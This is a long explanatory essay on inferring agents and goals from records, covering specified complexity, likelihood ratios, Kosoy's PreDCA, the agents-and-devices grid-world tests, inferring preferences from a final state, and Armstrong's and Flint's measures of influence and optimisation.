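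Montañez (2018), in *A Unified Model of Complex Specified Information*, showed that several such measures share one form. Replace 2^(−K(*x*)) with any function ν(*x*) that is never negative and is larger for more structured outcomes, and choose a number *r* at least as large as the sum of ν over all outcomes. Then

SC(*x*) = −log₂ [*r* × P(*x*) / ν(*x*)]

and the probability of *b* bits or more is again at most 2⁻ᵇ. The proof is steps 3 and 4 over again. Setting ν(*x*) to 2^(−K(*x*)) and *r* to 1 recovers the algorithmic version.

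Another choice leads straight back to the first view. Let F be the fraction of the *N* possible outcomes that rank at least as high as *x*, and let ν be 1/F. The sum of ν is then at most *N*(1 + ln *N*), which serves as *r*. If all outcomes are equally likely, the score works out as

−log₂ F − log₂(1 + ln *N*)

This is optimisation power minus a small charge. For the sorted row of pebbles it comes to 15.3 − 3.5 = 11.8 bits.

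This version, however, doesn't penalise the choice of ranking, so an investigator can choose one to suit the record. Hom, Yik and Montañez (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Two-Distribution Hypothesis Tests*, warn against adjusting a test in this way after seeing the data, which they call "SC-hacking". *"P Hacking" and natural selection* (2023) illustrates the more familiar version of the problem with somebody who tests 100 useless slimming drugs, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and so has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that appears to work. The algorithmic version corrects for this in the score by penalising description length, which is the best reason to prefer it.

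However, description length picks up every kind of order, much of it uninteresting. Dembski's introductory article *Specified Complexity Made Simple* traces the phrase "specified complexity" to the biologist Leslie Orgel and illustrates Orgel's three types of order with 40-letter strings. One repeats the word BOAT ten times, like a salt crystal. Another is a jumble, like a mixture of random polymers. The third spells out an English sentence, like a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. If the letters are chosen at random, each string has 188 bits of improbability. The BOAT string has by far the shortest program, so it gets the highest score, although Orgel meant the term for the sentence.

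A recent philosophical objection is less troubling, because the investigator can run the describing program and see whether it prints the record, without having to recognise the program as anything special. *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026) reports the objection, which comes from a critic named Cosgrove. He argues that the describing program must itself be incompressible and that nobody can tell an incompressible string from a random one, so nobody can determine whether a string has algorithmic specified complexity.

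### Exam papers, traps and risk scores

Hom and colleagues apply the inequality to an imaginary exam with fifty questions and five options for each. Two students get the same twenty questions wrong and choose the same wrong option every time. Under the baseline, students answer independently, get 92 per cent of questions right on average and pick among the wrong options at random. The ranking uses the share of jointly missed questions on which two papers give the same wrong answer. Hom and colleagues estimate the fraction of papers that would rank as high from ten million generated at random, rather than counting them all. Their bound is 3.5 per cent, under the 5 per cent they require. Nearly all of the 3.5 per cent is an allowance for sampling error, and an exact count would bring the bound below one in a million.

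So chance, as the baseline describes it, is a poor explanation, but cheating is only one of the alternatives. Two honest students who revised from the same faulty notes would also share wrong answers. The baseline leaves this out because Hom and colleagues assume that honest students' mistakes are more or less uncorrelated.

An earlier application is closer to detecting an unknown agent. *The Gopher's Gambit* (Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues, 2021) simulates gophers looking for food inside contraptions of wires and arrows, some of them traps and others assembled at random. A gopher with "intention perception" checks how well the parts connect and stays out if a random assembly would have a low probability of connecting so well. For one trap, in which all four occupied cells fit together properly, the upper bound on that probability is 2.6 × 10⁻¹². For one random assembly the bound is 34,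 which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Gophers that could run this test survived significantly better in most cases.

The test works because the designed traps are tidy. A later version of the experiment used a genetic algorithm to breed the traps. Tidy structure was much harder to achieve than deadliness, and the gophers' skill no longer gave them a strong advantage. A test like this will miss an agent whose work shows no pattern the investigator has thought of, however much harm the agent does.

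Hom and colleagues' 2023 paper also covers COMPAS, a dataset of American offenders' estimated risk of reoffending. The baseline is a fair distribution of risk scores, with white offenders' scores as the standard. Earlier work calculated that, under this baseline, the probability of African-American offenders' scores being at least as far from the standard as they were is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence against the students or the trap, yet people conclude from it that the data are biased, not that an agent arranged the scores. In all three cases the inequality is used to reject a baseline, and people infer the cheat and the trapper from what they already know about exams and traps.

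### Putting a price on a goal

A specification may describe something that nobody wanted. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, applies a similar penalty to goals. The penalty is part of PreDCA, a proposal in which an AI would find the person it ought to help by looking for agents that came before it and could have prevented its existence. The AI therefore needs a way to recognise a past agent and its goal.

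A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent might meet. In the form that the online discussion *PreDCA* uses, Kosoy's measure takes a policy and a candidate goal U, a function that scores how well any policy does:

*g* = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

goal-directedness = *g* − K(U)

So *g* is optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes, and the goal has to pay for its own description.

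Suppose someone takes one object from each of fifty trays. Every tray holds four objects, exactly one of them red, in no fixed position, and the person always takes the red one. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices is all red, so *g* is 100 bits for the goal "take the red one". If stating that goal takes 20 bits, the person scores 80. The goal "take precisely these fifty objects, in these positions" also has a *g* of 100 bits, but stating it takes about 100 bits, so it scores about zero. For the same reason, the measure gives a table no credit for the goal of being exactly the table it is.

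A commenter on *PreDCA* pointed out that if all sequences of actions are equally likely, anyone who acts for long enough will have performed more bits' worth of actions than it takes to describe their brain. The best-scoring goal would then be "behave exactly like this brain". A clock would also appear goal-directed, and more so the longer it runs, because "move exactly like this clock" is a short goal that almost no random sequence of movements achieves.

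The reply was to draw the random policies from a *simplicity prior*, which makes a policy less probable the longer its description. The clock's behaviour has a short program, so it is drawn fairly often, and its *g* is at most roughly the length of that program. Subtracting the length of the goal's description, which is about the same, leaves the clock with a score near zero. A system scores well only if its goal is much easier to describe than any policy that achieves the goal as well as the system does.

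It isn't obvious that this can ever happen, because "whichever policy best achieves U" is a short description of a policy. Kosoy's first solution was to penalise computing time as well as length, which counts against short programs that take very long to run. For example, a chess program that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation is short, but nobody could run it to the end, and one that plays well in reasonable time has to be much longer. Penalising computing time also partly answers the complaint that optimisation power reflects the size of the target and not the skill it takes to hit it. Kosoy later gave a definition that doesn't need the time penalty.

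The measure is harder to use on real records than the score for strings, because a record contains only the actions that the agent took, while a policy also covers situations that never arose. Its errors are also worse. Overlooking a short program makes a string's score too low, but overlooking a simple mechanism that would have served the goal equally well makes *g* too high, so investigators who miss such mechanisms will tend to infer an agent when there is none.

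### What remains when chance has gone

All these methods reject a baseline, which is only one account of how a record came about. Suppose the 100 heads are readings from a worn sensor that reports heads 99 per cent of the time. The probability of the record is then 37 per cent, or 1.5 bits, and subtracting the 20 bits gives a score of −18.5. The same record scores 80 bits against a fair coin, which correctly rules out the fair coin but gives no evidence about whether a person or a fault produced the heads.

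An investigator also cannot rule out all mechanical explanations at once. Suppose the baseline mixes every computable process, with less weight on those that take longer to describe. One process in the mixture prints exactly the record in question and nothing else, and its weight is about 2^(−K(*x*)). The record's improbability is therefore at most about K(*x*), and its score is at most about zero. This holds for every possible record, including a city or a library.

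Yet step 2 of the filter requires something like this. Fitelson and colleagues point out that Dembski wants to reject chance as a category, and says that one must know beforehand which probability distributions could have been operating. They object that this requires a kind of omniscience and makes design much too hard to infer. Someone who finds a watch on a heath can reasonably infer a watchmaker without first surveying every physical process that might assemble a watch.

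In *The advantages of theft over toil*, Wilkins and Elsberry (2001) describe the filter as an argument from ignorance. Its verdict depends on which laws and processes the investigator knows about, and a small change in that knowledge can reverse it. For example, someone who didn't know that waves sort shingle would conclude that every graded beach was designed. They are surely right, and the solution is to allow "don't know" as an answer when no known explanation fits.

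This is also why the method fails against evolution. Dembski proposed a "Law of Conservation of Information", on which chance and natural laws cannot generate complex specified information. Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, found significant errors in his reasoning and no reason to accept the claim. Among other things, they object that Dembski switches baselines, sometimes treating all outcomes as equally likely and sometimes using what he knows of an event's history. Montañez's inequality doesn't support the proposed law, because it limits only how often a process with baseline P produces high scores *measured against P*. Natural selection is a different process from random assembly, so a score measured against random assembly doesn't limit what selection can produce.

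Rejecting explanations one at a time can eliminate the true one, even when the list is complete. Fitelson and colleagues describe an urn that somebody has filled from one of two buckets, so that either 10 per cent or 1 per cent of its balls are green. Ten draws produce seven green balls, which has a probability of about 9 in a million on the 10 per cent hypothesis and about 1 in a trillion on the 1 per cent hypothesis. A sufficiently strict investigator would reject both, although one of them must be true. It is more sensible to compare the two hypotheses, which favours 10 per cent by a factor of about 7.5 million.

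Dembski has resisted this comparative approach for years. Dembski (2012), in *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, tells another critic, Robin Collins, that the approach has been around for at least two centuries and that he still finds it inadequate. In a reply to Fitelson and colleagues on the website Metanexus, he presents specifications as a generalisation of R. A. Fisher's rejection regions, the sets of results that count against a hypothesis. The second part of that reply, *Another Way to Detect Design?*, argues that people must decide which event to use before they can compare its probability under chance and under design. In the Caputo case, the event would be "at least 40 Democrats" rather than the exact sequence, and choosing it requires having already found the pattern.

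An investigator can compare the hypotheses using the exact sequence of results. Suppose a cheat makes no exceptions half the time, and otherwise makes one exception in an election picked at random. Each sequence with a single exception then has a probability of 1 in 82 under cheating and 1 in 2.2 trillion under the fair urn, which favours cheating by a factor of about 27 billion. Dembski is right that this comparison still relies on a pattern. The pattern is now part of the hypothesis about what Caputo wanted, which includes a motive and makes a prediction, and which an investigator can compare with the roulette wheel as well as the urn.

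## Third view: an agent explains the record better than a mechanism does

On the third view, a record is evidence of an agent if it would have been more probable with an agent at work than without one. Caputo's 41 ballot results, for example, are about 27 billion times as probable if he was cheating as they are if he used a fair urn. That number is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here, a ratio above one favours the agent. To calculate it, the investigator needs an account of what an agent would have done, which the first two views do not require.

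### From tail areas to likelihood ratios

One of Yudkowsky's readers argued for this approach when objecting to optimisation power. Suppose we know that any agent that might have been present would achieve at least 100 bits, and the outcome scores only 10. That score is evidence against an agent, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

The reader compared the mistake to a common misuse of p-values in statistics. A p-value is a *tail area*, the total probability of every result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimisation power is the logarithm of a tail area, so both measures include results that didn't happen, although the evidence is only the observed result.

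The reader granted that a high score would be good evidence if an agent were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose the possible scores range from 0 to 100 bits. An agent would then score between 10 and 11 bits with a probability of 1 in 100, while a score in that range would arise by chance with a probability of 1 in 2,048. The likelihood ratio of about 20 favours an agent, but far less strongly than the tail area of 1 in 1,024 suggests. On the same assumption, a score below 6 bits counts against an agent.

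A smaller case shows how abruptly the evidence can change. Take 1,024 equally likely outcomes and an agent that gets the best one nine times in ten. If the best outcome happens, the likelihood ratio is

0.9 ÷ (1/1,024) ≈ 920

Suppose that when this agent fails, it ends up with one of the other 1,023 outcomes at random. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits, only one fewer than the best, but it is ten times less probable with the agent than without.

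Even with a likelihood ratio of 920, an agent may still be very unlikely. By Bayes' rule, the odds on an agent given the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior probability of an agent was one in a million, it rises to only about 0.09 per cent. In a busy workshop, where the prior probability might be a half, the same outcome would make an agent 99.9 per cent probable.

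Repeated success can overcome a low starting probability. If the one-in-a-million agent would pursue the same goal independently on each occasion, seeing the best outcome a second time raises its probability to 46 per cent, and a third time to 99.9 per cent. Middling results lower the probability, because each has a ratio below one.

### What an unknown agent would have done

The figure of nine times in ten was simply given. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002) that arguments for a designer lack this kind of figure.

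Sober, Fitelson and Stephens used the urn and its two buckets to show that an observation can be improbable under a hypothesis and still favour it, if the observation is even less probable under the alternative. Sober therefore compares hypotheses using the *law of likelihood*, which states that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. The law alone can't settle which hypothesis to believe, because it leaves out how plausible each was beforehand.

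Sober applies this to the biochemist Michael Behe, who argues that natural selection is very unlikely to have produced systems with many interdependent parts, such as the one that clots blood. Sober replies that even if Behe were right, this would not favour a designer until somebody worked out how probable those systems would be if a designer had made them.

That probability depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, defends Sober's position that the bare hypothesis of a designer implies nothing about either. Whatever the probability that one designer would have produced the observed result, we can consistently imagine another designer with any other probability of producing it. An investigator can add assumptions about the designer's aims and abilities, but needs good evidence for them that doesn't depend on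 the result being explained.

In the example of the eight pebbles, the strength of the evidence depends on what the agent is assumed to want. Suppose an unknown agent is equally likely to want each of the 40,320 orders, and always gets the order it wants. A sorted row then has a probability of 1 in 40,320 whether the agent or chance produced it, so it is no evidence of an agent. If instead one agent in a hundred wants the pebbles in order of size, the likelihood ratio is about 400. An investigator cannot tell from the row alone which assumption is right, and needs outside knowledge, such as how children tend to arrange pebbles on a beach.

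*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022), a reply to Sober in *Philosophy of Science*, objects that his restriction on extra assumptions is too strict because it would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. The paper argues that the case for a designer of living things is testable, and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and unifies the facts poorly.

Yudkowsky's example of alien cables partly supports the objection. An investigator who is very unsure of the aliens' ultimate aims could still think good cables fairly probable, because so many goals require moving electricity. But this assumes that most agents need power, and the investigator needs grounds for that assumption too.

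Another reply is to infer the designer's aims from the object itself. Lutz considers such attempts, including one by the philosopher Lydia McGrew, and answers that they assume a designer who makes decisions much as humans do. The inference can also be circular. Anyone can propose a designer who wanted cats to have holes in their fur where their eyes are. That hypothesis fits every cat, but the designer adds nothing to the statement that cats have these holes. Lutz recommends that supporters of intelligent design describe their designer and then test the description.

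Sober and Lutz are right that "some agent or other" predicts nothing, so an investigator has to spread the probability over particular goals. One way is to give goals with longer descriptions lower probabilities. If "in order of size" takes 10 bits to describe, that goal has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the sorted row favours an agent by a factor of about 39. Subtracting description length from improbability, as in the second view, gave the same figure. The second view's score can therefore also serve as a likelihood ratio, provided that real agents tend to have goals that are short to describe in the investigator's language, an assumption for which Sober could fairly ask for evidence.

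### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the system's construction, while the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

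Three of their examples show when each stance is useful. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

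The calculation needs a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A *device* is a rule that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next output. An *agent* is a goal together with a policy that mostly pursues it. The investigator averages over many possible devices to get the probability D of the recorded outputs, and over many possible agents to get the probability A. If agents and devices start out equally probable, then

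P(agent | record) = A ÷ (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a grid world, a simple simulation in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons.

In the device model, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts. A typical device nearly always makes the same move in the same context, but the investigator doesn't know which move, and has to learn it from the record. With a uniform prior, the probability of a move is

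(times the triangle has made this move in this context + 1) ÷ (times it has been in this context + 4)

In the agent model, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon is equally likely to be the goal. The investigator works out the best move towards each balloon from every cell. The agent is *nearly greedy*: it makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. All values of ε from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. If exactly one move is best at each step, and the triangle makes the best move on B of T steps, the probability of its moves given that goal is

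(1/3)^(T − B) ÷ [(T + 1) × C(T, B)]

where C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose B steps out of T.

Suppose the triangle moves ten steps up an empty corridor to the red balloon, and each step is the only best move towards red and a wrong move for the other balloons. The probability of this record is 1/11 if red is the goal, or about 1/44 after averaging over the four balloons. If all ten steps occur in the same context, the device model gives 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, or 1/286. The record is therefore 6.5 times as probable with an agent as with a device, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is 87 per cent.

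The table shows the published results. The middle columns give minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit. The odds are calculated from the difference between these values.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
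| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Changed goals, with a model that allows this | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Changed goals, with a model that does not | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 1 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

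(For the wall-turning run, the published posterior implies a difference of 17.24 rather than 25.46. The device would still win by about 30 million to 1.)

The wasteful route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence for an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it leaves a longer record and simple reactions explain it badly. This is encouraging for anyone looking for an embedded agent, since such an agent will make mistakes.

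The run in which the triangle changed goals is more worrying. The record overwhelmingly favours an agent if the agent model allows a change of goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), but overwhelmingly favours a device if the model allows no change. Enormous odds therefore show only that one model fits the record better than the other, and both may be poor descriptions of what happened.

The tests also measure whether a goal describes the triangle's movements better than a simple reaction does, which is slightly different from detecting an agent. The experimenter chose the triangle's routes, so a person was behind the circles and the wall-turning too. The method correctly finds that a simple reaction describes those movements better than any of the four goals, but that doesn't mean no agent was involved. The wall-turning run also didn't test "avoid walls" as an explanation, because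 it wasn't one of the candidate goals.

The starting probability also matters. If an agent is given a one-in-a-million chance at the start, the run to the magenta balloon, which favours an agent 940 to 1, still leaves the probability of an agent below one in a thousand. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the further problem of distinguishing a goal from a more finely specified version of it.

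In principle, the method could cover every device that a computer can simulate, with a prior of 2^(−length) for a program of a given length. But it would then have the same problem as Kosoy's measure, because a short program can take a goal and work out the best actions, which limits how strongly a record can favour an agent over a device. Penalising computing time helps here too, but if the penalty doesn't count agents' planning time, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice. That may work, but they chose this adjustment to the prior rather than learning it from a record.

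The largest obstacle to using the method on an arbitrary record is that someone must first identify the system and separate its inputs from its outputs. In a record of Emmy's world, none of these are labelled. Caspar Oesterheld's 2016 work is closer to her situation. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), he combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem in cellular automata (grids whose cells change by fixed rules), but didn't consider specific models of behaviour.

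Later researchers have mostly changed the models or the settings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* applies to any variables in a causal model. It derives its model of behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that fits what is known and assumes the least beyond it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) moves from small grid worlds to more complex environments, but it also uses a policy's internal workings, which a record of behaviour may not include.

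Recent results also suggest that the nearly greedy policy is a poor model of some agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured how often language-model agents in grid worlds made an optimal move. The agents did worse on larger grids and among more obstacles, and their accuracy fell steadily with distance from the goal up to about 20 steps. The nearly greedy policy has the same error rate everywhere, so using it to model these agents could make the evidence for them look weaker than it is.

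*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proposes separating such assumptions in experiments on people by using one model for the task, another for how the agent turns beliefs into decisions, and a third for how those decisions relate to the data. Researchers can then compare several accounts of the agent. No choice of statistical model resolves the further problem of whether passive data can distinguish an agent from a device that behaves identically.

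### Inferring a goal from a single final state

The grid-world method needs a record of every move. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to infer a goal from the final state alone.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" describes a robot that arrives in a room where a person called Alice has been living. Alice asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

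The method works like this:

1. Describe each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and describe a goal by a weight for each feature. A state's reward is the weighted sum of its features.
2. Assume that Alice usually makes good choices for her goal. When her options lead to similar total rewards she acts almost at random, and when one is much better she nearly always takes it.
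3. For a candidate goal, calculate the probability of each history that ends in the observed state. This is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of Alice's action and the probability of what followed.
4. Add up those probabilities to get the probability of the observed state given that goal.
5. Find the goal that makes this total as large as possible, after allowing for how plausible each goal was beforehand.

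In symbols, the fourth step is

P(final state | goal) = Σ P(history | goal)

where the sum covers every history that ends in the final state. There may be far too many histories to list, so Shah and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works through the steps in order and reuses the totals for each state.

Suppose Alice has two equally short routes to a door, one of which goes over the vase and breaks it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time. If she does care, she takes the safe route 99 per cent of the time. After one trip, an intact vase favours the hypothesis that she cares by only about 2 to 1. After ten trips, the probability that the vase is intact is 90 per cent if she cares and 1 in 1,024 if she doesn't, so an intact vase favours that hypothesis by about 930 to 1. The vase is in the same state after one trip as after ten, and the evidence is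 stronger after ten only because she had more chances to break it.

If Alice never had a reason to go near the vase, its survival is no evidence of her preferences. Shah and colleagues tested this with a vase far from her route. Their robot gave broken vases almost no weight and walked over it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which the vase was in her way.

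The method succeeded in the other test environments. In one, a toy train ran round a track, and the robot correctly inferred that Alice cared about the train being intact but not about where it was. A robot using a rival method, which penalised any change from the initial state, broke the train to stop it moving. In another environment, two apples lay in a basket that had started empty, and the robot inferred that it should pick more.

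The robot could not tell some goals apart. When Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running, it inferred both that she wanted a working train and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have led to nearly the same state.

The robot's conclusions also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wanted the things she was working towards. For example, if it assumes she collected only two apples in 100 steps, it will infer that she didn't want apples very much.

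Shah and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept. They used small grid worlds and hand-chosen features, and assumed complete knowledge of how the environment works. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) then placed the method in a general framework that treats many kinds of human behaviour, from corrections to demonstrations, as choices that reveal a goal. The state of a room counts as one such choice. For example, an untrodden carpet suggests that people have deliberately kept off it.

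In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) worked on larger environments, where adding up every history is impractical. They trained *inverse models* to estimate what probably happened just before a given state, then used them to simulate Alice's actions backwards. They also had the computer learn the features. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single state of an expert performing it.

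All this work assumes that somebody was there and is used to infer what they wanted. To detect an agent, we must also consider the hypothesis that the room was empty. The vase is certain to survive in an empty room where nothing else could knock it over, but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten trips by an Alice who cares about it. An intact vase is therefore very slight evidence that nobody was there.

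The apples are better evidence of an agent. If the basket started empty and apples reach it only when somebody carries them, two apples in it show that somebody put them there. They don't show this if the basket might have started with two apples. An investigator therefore needs to know how the environment behaves on its own, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that without this knowledge it is hard to tell whether people produced a given feature of the final state.

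## Fourth view: a small part steers a large one

Comparing an agent with a mechanism requires a list of goals that the agent might have had, but the fourth view needs no such list. On this view, we trace where the influence in a record came from, and a small part of the world that determines what happens to a large part is a likely agent. For example, if one person sorted all the pebbles on a beach by size, someone with a complete record could trace every pebble's movement back to that person's hands without knowing what the person was trying to do.

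The idea comes from the reply to Shmi in the thread under So8res's post. The replier called a small part that steers a large one a *determining nexus* and described it as "shaping what the negentropy is used on". Negentropy is how far a system falls short of complete disorder, and it is roughly what makes energy usable. For example, a driver with a twentieth of the car's mass decides whether a full tank of petrol goes into a trip to the coast or into a bonfire, though the energy ends up as waste heat either way.

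The replier called this a screening test with low sensitivity and half-jokingly suggested defining the weak or contented agents it misses as non-agents. A test that misses many agents can still be useful if most of the things it finds are agents.

### Measuring influence

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made the idea more definite in a 2015 post, *Detecting agents and subagents*. Armstrong thought it would be easy to hide an agent in the ordinary motions of the solar system, so he looked only for agents with a large impact. If we wanted to predict the future from a slice of space-time around the moment when somebody switches on a superintelligent AI, the AI would be the most useful thing to know about. Armstrong therefore defines the agent as the part of the slice that it is most valuable to know about, or that it would be most valuable to change.

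Armstrong defines "valuable" by imagining an agent that only wants to gather resources. It sees every detail of the slice but can pass only a short message to an active copy of itself. The agent would almost certainly mention any rival, because a rival uses up resources. In another version, the agent can flip some of the bits in the slice, and the important bits are the ones it prefers to flip.

Something can meet one half of Armstrong's definition but not the other. A falling barometer is worth knowing about if a storm is coming, but moving its needle won't stop the storm. Only the second half, about what it would be valuable to change, identifies parts that steer.

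Importance can also shift from one place to another. Before the AI exists, importance is concentrated in the events that lead to its creation, and it peaks when the AI starts. If the AI's importance later drops suddenly, the AI has either failed or created another agent to act for it. A simultaneous jump in importance elsewhere would suggest where that agent is.

A follow-up post from September 2015, *Agents detecting agents*, turns importance into a number. Let *v* be some quantity that an imagined agent wants to maximise, and let W be an event. Then

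importance of W = the size of the difference between the expected *v* if W happens and the expected *v* if it doesn't

Suppose a logger expects to take 1,000 tonnes of timber from a valley if nobody else is there, 400 tonnes if a rival is at work, and 990 tonnes if a rockfall blocks one of the paths. The rival's importance is 600 tonnes and the rockfall's is 10 tonnes.

Armstrong imagines an extreme version of the logger, an agent that spreads out to fill all the space it can reach. Any other agent in that space will be noticed, get in its way, or have too little influence to affect its plans. It is enough to estimate how this dangerous agent's plans would have gone, without building it.

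The choice of *v* needs care. If the imagined agent wanted staples when a certain AI was on and paperclips when it was off, that AI would be very important to it only because *v* refers to the AI. Armstrong therefore uses a wide class of quantities that have no built-in connection with the event, and takes the largest importance that any of them gives. To give this number a scale, the post compares it with the importance of known agents, such as an AI built to maximise something or a single human.

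A commenter on the first post objected that Armstrong had really defined powerful things. Armstrong had already conceded that the definition might pick out something other than an agent, but added that any such thing would also matter a great deal. That is a fair defence if the goal is to keep dangerous AIs under control, but it doesn't help much with detecting past agents, because an asteroid on course for the valley would matter more than either logger.

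Kosoy's PreDCA avoids this problem by testing for agency first. Its *precursor detection* considers only programs that already count as agents. An agent is a precursor of a later AI if it could have followed some policy that would have stopped the AI from ever running. A failed power cable could also have stopped the AI from running, but the cable isn't a precursor because it isn't an agent.

The framework even uses influence to decide which programs are running. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of a robot that moves left if a program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. The physical world would differ depending on the output, so the program must be running somewhere in it.

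The person who pressed the AI's start button is a precursor. But Soto points out that the person's cat is also one, because it could have gnawed through the cable, and that distant aliens are too, because they could have invaded the Earth long ago. Kosoy narrows the list by asking how directly each candidate affects the AI. One way to measure this is to suppose that a candidate had acted at random for a while and work out how much its actions would show up in what the AI observes. Someone in the same room would score far higher than the aliens.

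If the AI's account of history already implies that a certain person built it, then supposing that person had done otherwise contradicts the account, and what would have happened can't be calculated. Kosoy suggests starting from a slightly vaguer account that leaves the person's choice open. Anyone with a complete record has to do something similar, because the record also includes what each candidate did.

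The cat could have prevented the outcome, but so could almost anything else nearby, so we can't tell from this ability whether something was steering.

### Sparks, avalanches and weather

A burning match releases about a thousand joules. If it sets fire to a hectare of forest with 20 tonnes of dry fuel, the fire releases roughly 3.6 × 10¹¹ joules, more than 300 million times as much. The match determines where the forest's usable energy goes, as the replier required, but a spark from a falling rock could have done the same. Similarly, a lump of snow falling from a branch can set off an avalanche of thousands of tonnes.

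The weather is an even harder case. In the early 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny changes in the starting numbers of a simple weather model grew until the forecasts no longer resembled each other. One gust of wind may therefore determine whether there is a storm some weeks later. The same is true of every other gust, though, so this kind of influence doesn't single out any part of the atmosphere. A gust also couldn't reliably cause a storm, because its effect depends on the rest of the atmosphere.

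These examples mostly lack the condition that Flint puts at the centre of *The ground of optimization*, which is that the system keeps heading for the same target when something disturbs it. If somebody moves one ball during a game of billiards, all the balls are likely to come to rest in different places. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. But if Flint's imaginary building crew finds in the morning that someone has removed a few walls overnight, they put them back, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint.

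Few computer programs recover like this, but Flint describes one that finds the square root of two by making repeated small corrections to a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through with a very different number, the program takes longer but arrives at the same answer.

A review published with Flint's essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant. A system that reaches its target from any starting point within some range will also reach it after any disturbance that leaves the system within that range. The reviewer is right, and the point is useful for reading records, because each disturbance is a new test of whether the system moves toward the same target.

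Flint's definition applies to whole systems, while the fourth view is about one part of a system. We can combine them by asking whether the outcome would have changed if that part had been different, and whether it would have changed if the rest of the system had been different.

| | Disturbing the rest changes the outcome | Disturbing the rest makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the part changes the outcome | One gust of wind in the weather | A robot's instructions for where to put a vase |
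| Altering the part makes no difference | A spectator at a billiard table | The starting place of one pebble on a beach sorted by waves |

An agent that steers its surroundings should be in the top right-hand cell. Flint notes that a system containing a robot and a vase is easy to divide into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. The robot can cope with many kinds of changes to the vase and the room, but cutting one wire inside the robot may leave it useless. Fragility in one small place, with robustness almost everywhere else, is a much better sign of an agent than a large effect.

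Even so, the spark can get into the same cell. A dry enough forest won't burn without a spark, but with one it will burn however the twigs lie. The spark differs in offering only one alternative to leaving the forest alone. Flint's measure for this is *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change would make the system head for a different target just as reliably. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a chosen point on the hillside. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

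As a rough measure, a part whose settings reliably lead to N different outcomes controls log₂ N bits. The spark controls one bit (burn or don't burn), while a robot that can put the vase on any of 1,024 squares controls ten. But a railway worker with a single lever also controls only one bit, and a thermostat dial with 20 positions controls about 4.3, so the number of bits doesn't establish whether there was an agent.

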